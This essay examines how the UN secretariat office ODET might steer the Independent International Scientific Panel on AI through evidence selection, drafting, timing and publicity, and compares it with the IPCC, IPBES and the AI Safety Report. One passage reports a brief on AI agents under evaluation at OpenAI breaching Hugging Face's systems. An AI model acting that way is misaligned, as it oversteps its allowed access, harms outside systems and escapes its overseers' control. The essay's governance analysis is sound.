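Staff could shape a report most easily by choosing the evidence. The preliminary report has 386 numbered references, and Maria Ressa told governments in June that the members had roughly a month to argue over the contents, according to the United Nations transcript. Nobody can survey all the research on AI in that time. If staff drew up the first list of studies, members would still be free to judge each one, but they would mostly consider studies on that list.

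The references include publications by UNESCO, ITU and OHCHR, all of which lent the Panel rapporteurs. These citations aren't suspicious in themselves, since readers would expect a chapter on AI and human rights to cite the UN's human rights office, and the members may have chosen all these sources themselves. A record of who proposed each source would show whether the members chose them.

Drafting matters because the first version of a sentence tends to survive. Members could record a disagreement when they signed off the finished report, but few people would do so over one adjective or the order of two risks. In the governance chapter, for example, the Panel describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. This conclusion suits the UN, and it comes close to a recommendation in a report that isn't supposed to make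 any. The members could easily have written it unaided. Several governments praised the UN's role at the June briefing, and Ressa welcomed what they said. But readers can't tell whether a member or an official suggested the line.

The members' own working methods make hidden steering harder. Yoshua Bengio told governments that the Panel as a whole chose the themes of its seven working groups, and that every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. An official who pushed a point in one group would risk 39 other people noticing. It is unclear how many of them had time to look, since most were already attending two or three meetings a week.

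Staff also influence a report through its timetable. A topic that reaches the members late gets less discussion, whoever caused the delay. The secretariat does not control all of the timetable, though. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel's reports have to be ready for the Dialogue, a political meeting whose date the Panel does not set.

The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so many readers will see only the summary in their own language. According to the summary, the report gives a balanced analysis of risks and opportunities, while the web page highlights one "central warning", that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. This is a fair reading of the report, and the Co-Chairs may have chosen it. But highlighting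 one warning is still a decision about emphasis, and the sign-off procedure that Bengio described covered the report but not its publicity.

The timing of the Panel's first thematic brief, a shorter report on a single issue, raises a similar question. The brief assesses an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is dated 21 September, when world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the two named press contacts were ODET staff.

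Somebody chose to publish an unedited text in time for the leaders' meeting rather than an edited one a few weeks later. There are good reasons to publish quickly after a serious incident, and the press release is so blunt that officials are unlikely to have watered down the findings. The choice was an ordinary editorial one if the Panel's members made it, but if ODET did, the secretariat had a say in when and in what state the Panel's science reached governments.

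### What a firewall would have to stop

None of this shows that staff have steered the Panel. Tucker and colleagues want "a clear firewall" between the scientific work and the secretariat because ODET has its own policy mandate. ODET oversees the Global Digital Compact, and the Panel's reports will feed into the Compact's review in 2027, according to the UN's FAQ. ODET therefore helps produce evidence for a review of its own main task, which is the conflict they worry about. The Panel's future may also come up at that review, which gives Panel members a reason to stay on good terms with ODET.

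Tucker and colleagues do not explain how the firewall would work. A partial one already exists, described in a footnote on the last page of the preliminary report. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the Panel on content and language, and to their university on administrative matters, but they also have to meet the secretariat's requirements on coordination, timelines and sharing what they produce. This prevents ODET from telling them what to write, but it doesn't clearly prevent ODET from reading and commenting on their drafts.

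The footnote also covers only those three people. The report doesn't define the nine rapporteurs' role or explain who they answered to. If they wrote summaries that later became chapters, they had more influence over the text than anyone on ODET's logistics team.

One safeguard would be to let ODET staff read the Panel's drafts but require them to put any comment on the substance in writing, where all 40 members could see it. This would be more practical than keeping every draft from staff until publication, because the people who arrange translation, layout and press work need to see the text beforehand.

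In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke worries more about rules than offices. He writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, so Resolution 79/325 did not set out how the Panel should arrive at its rules of procedure. The two Co-Chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write and apply the rules while relying on what he calls a fragmented UN system. He adds that most Panel members are unfamiliar with UN politics and procedure.

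Staff may have the most influence when they advise on procedure. Scientists who are new to the UN will naturally ask officials how things are usually done, and may get the kind of self-serving advice that Oweke describes. Early advice on who may attend meetings or see drafts could affect every later report, even if staff never change a finding.

Written rules don't automatically prevent a secretariat from steering a panel. The European Union has a scientific panel under its AI Act, and the EU's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) requires that panel to adopt rules, by simple majority, on matters such as its tasks and voting, and to review them at least every two years. This gives the EU's experts a firmer rulebook than the UN's, but their secretariat proposes the rules and can block them by withholding its agreement.

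### What governments asked in June

Governments put some of these concerns to Bengio and Ressa at the General Assembly's briefing on 19 June 2026. The European Union asked how the Panel handles conflicts of interest, since many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations. The United Kingdom asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members and non-members had divided the drafting.

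Ressa told the EU that everyone has an interest in what the Panel finds, which she considered healthy and distinct from interference. She listed safeguards against interference, namely repeated disclosures of members' interests, confidentiality arrangements, clear and limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. After the UK spoke, she added that the members draft collectively and that any of them can challenge wording, add evidence or record that they cannot support a passage.

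She answered the EU's question about access in outline, but did not explain what the limited roles were or who enforced them. The safeguards she described also work mainly against outsiders, and the secretariat's staff are insiders. Confidentiality can protect members from lobbying, but it also prevents anyone else from checking what the staff do.

Neither Co-Chair answered the UK's questions about what non-members had drafted and whether the methodology would be published, or directly answered its question about how the Panel would set priorities over its three-year mandate. There were far more questions than there was time to answer, so the Co-Chairs may not have been evading these. The EU said it would send a fuller list in writing, and the President of the General Assembly said the Panel would report back on written questions later.

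The preliminary report, published twelve days after the briefing, partly answered the UK's question. It listed the drafting staff and their reporting lines, but not which passages they had worked on. The Panel's September press release repeated the FAQ's description of the secretariat almost word for word, including the offer of substantive support, and added no detail about staff roles.

The report also raises doubts about Ressa's assurance that dissent stays visible. According to its disclaimer, the members broadly agree, but nobody is expected to endorse every point. Some disagreements therefore probably remained, but readers cannot see where. Tucker and colleagues criticise this as a "smoothed" consensus. It also makes influence harder to trace, because readers cannot tell a compromise between two scientists from one that an official suggested.

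In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest connected to donors who had financed AI companies. The EU's question was about the Panel's members and their employers. The missing detail there is who reads the members' disclosures and what happens next. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee that could make members step aside from a topic. They note that the climate panel keeps individual forms confidential but has a committee review them. If the Panel's secretariat reviewed the forms instead, its staff would gain some power over which scientists worked on which chapters.

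### How three other bodies handle it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, are the usual models for a scientific panel of this kind. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is closer in subject. It began with the UK's 2023 AI summit.

| Body | Who hosts the secretariat | Who pays | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
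| The Panel | UN Secretariat (ODET coordinates) | Mainly voluntary donors | The 40 members |
| IPCC | World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency | Mostly governments, voluntarily | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| IPBES | UN Environment Programme, in Bonn | Mostly governments, voluntarily | Governments approve the summary |
| International AI Safety Report | UK AI Security Institute | UK government | The chair and expert writers, after comments from government nominees |

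Tucker and colleagues call government approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, ahead of funding, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In April 2014, for instance, governments meeting in Berlin took charts of emissions by country income group out of an IPCC summary. The scientists kept the material in the longer report, which far fewer people read.

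Funding cuts have mostly threatened a panel's ability to do its work. In early 2025 the United States stopped funding the unit that supported the IPCC's group on reducing emissions. This made the group's job harder but gave the US government no control over the wording. A donor could still threaten a cut to influence a text, and that would be harder to detect than a deleted chart.

Hosting has attracted less criticism. Neither Tucker and colleagues nor Oweke describes it as a problem at the IPCC or IPBES, although both organisations rely on UN bodies that have their own policy interests. One reason may be that the IPCC separates administration from scientific support. Its secretariat in Geneva organises meetings and handles the budget, while small technical support units help the authors and work under the scientists who lead each group. Governments usually pay for these units, which creates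 some dependence on donors. Even so, the IPCC already practises the separation that Tucker and colleagues want.

The AI Safety Report is the closest match to the Panel, because no government approves its text and its host has a direct interest in AI policy. When the UK asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the report, Ressa replied that the Panel had relied on its synthesis of AI capabilities and risks. Some of the Panel's evidence was therefore first selected with support from another secretariat, one run by a single government.

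Governments don't approve the Panel's reports, which spares it the problem that has hurt the IPCC most but also removes a check. Delegates who argue over every line of a summary would quickly notice a sentence that favoured the host. The Panel also reports every year, while the IPCC takes six or seven years over a cycle of reports and IPBES about three, so there is less time to find errors and slanted passages. Bengio told governments that the Panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. Until it does, its support staff may be the only non-members who regularly see the text before publication. Hosting could therefore matter more for the Panel than it has for the older bodies.

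### The documents that would settle it

Terms of reference for the secretariat would be the simplest document to publish. They would need to define substantive support, state who can request it and explain what a rapporteur does. The UN could also expand the footnote about the drafting staff into a list of reporting lines for everyone who works on the text, including people on loan from the agencies. Both documents would take only a few pages and wouldn't need a new resolution.

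The Panel would have to provide the rules of procedure. The useful parts would be those on members stepping aside, staff access to drafts, and approval of press material and publication dates. It would also help to know who drafted the rules.

All of these would show what staff are allowed to do, but it would take drafting records to show what they did. The IPCC publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished, and the Panel could do the same with comments from its staff. Members, especially those whose governments watch them closely, might speak less freely if their remarks became public, but the Panel could leave out their names and still identify every comment from staff. The case for a firewall would be much weaker if the records showed staff only correcting grammar and chasing deadlines. But if they showed that ODET had proposed the line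 about a UN platform, the fact that 40 members signed off the report would not be enough to show that staff hadn't steered it.
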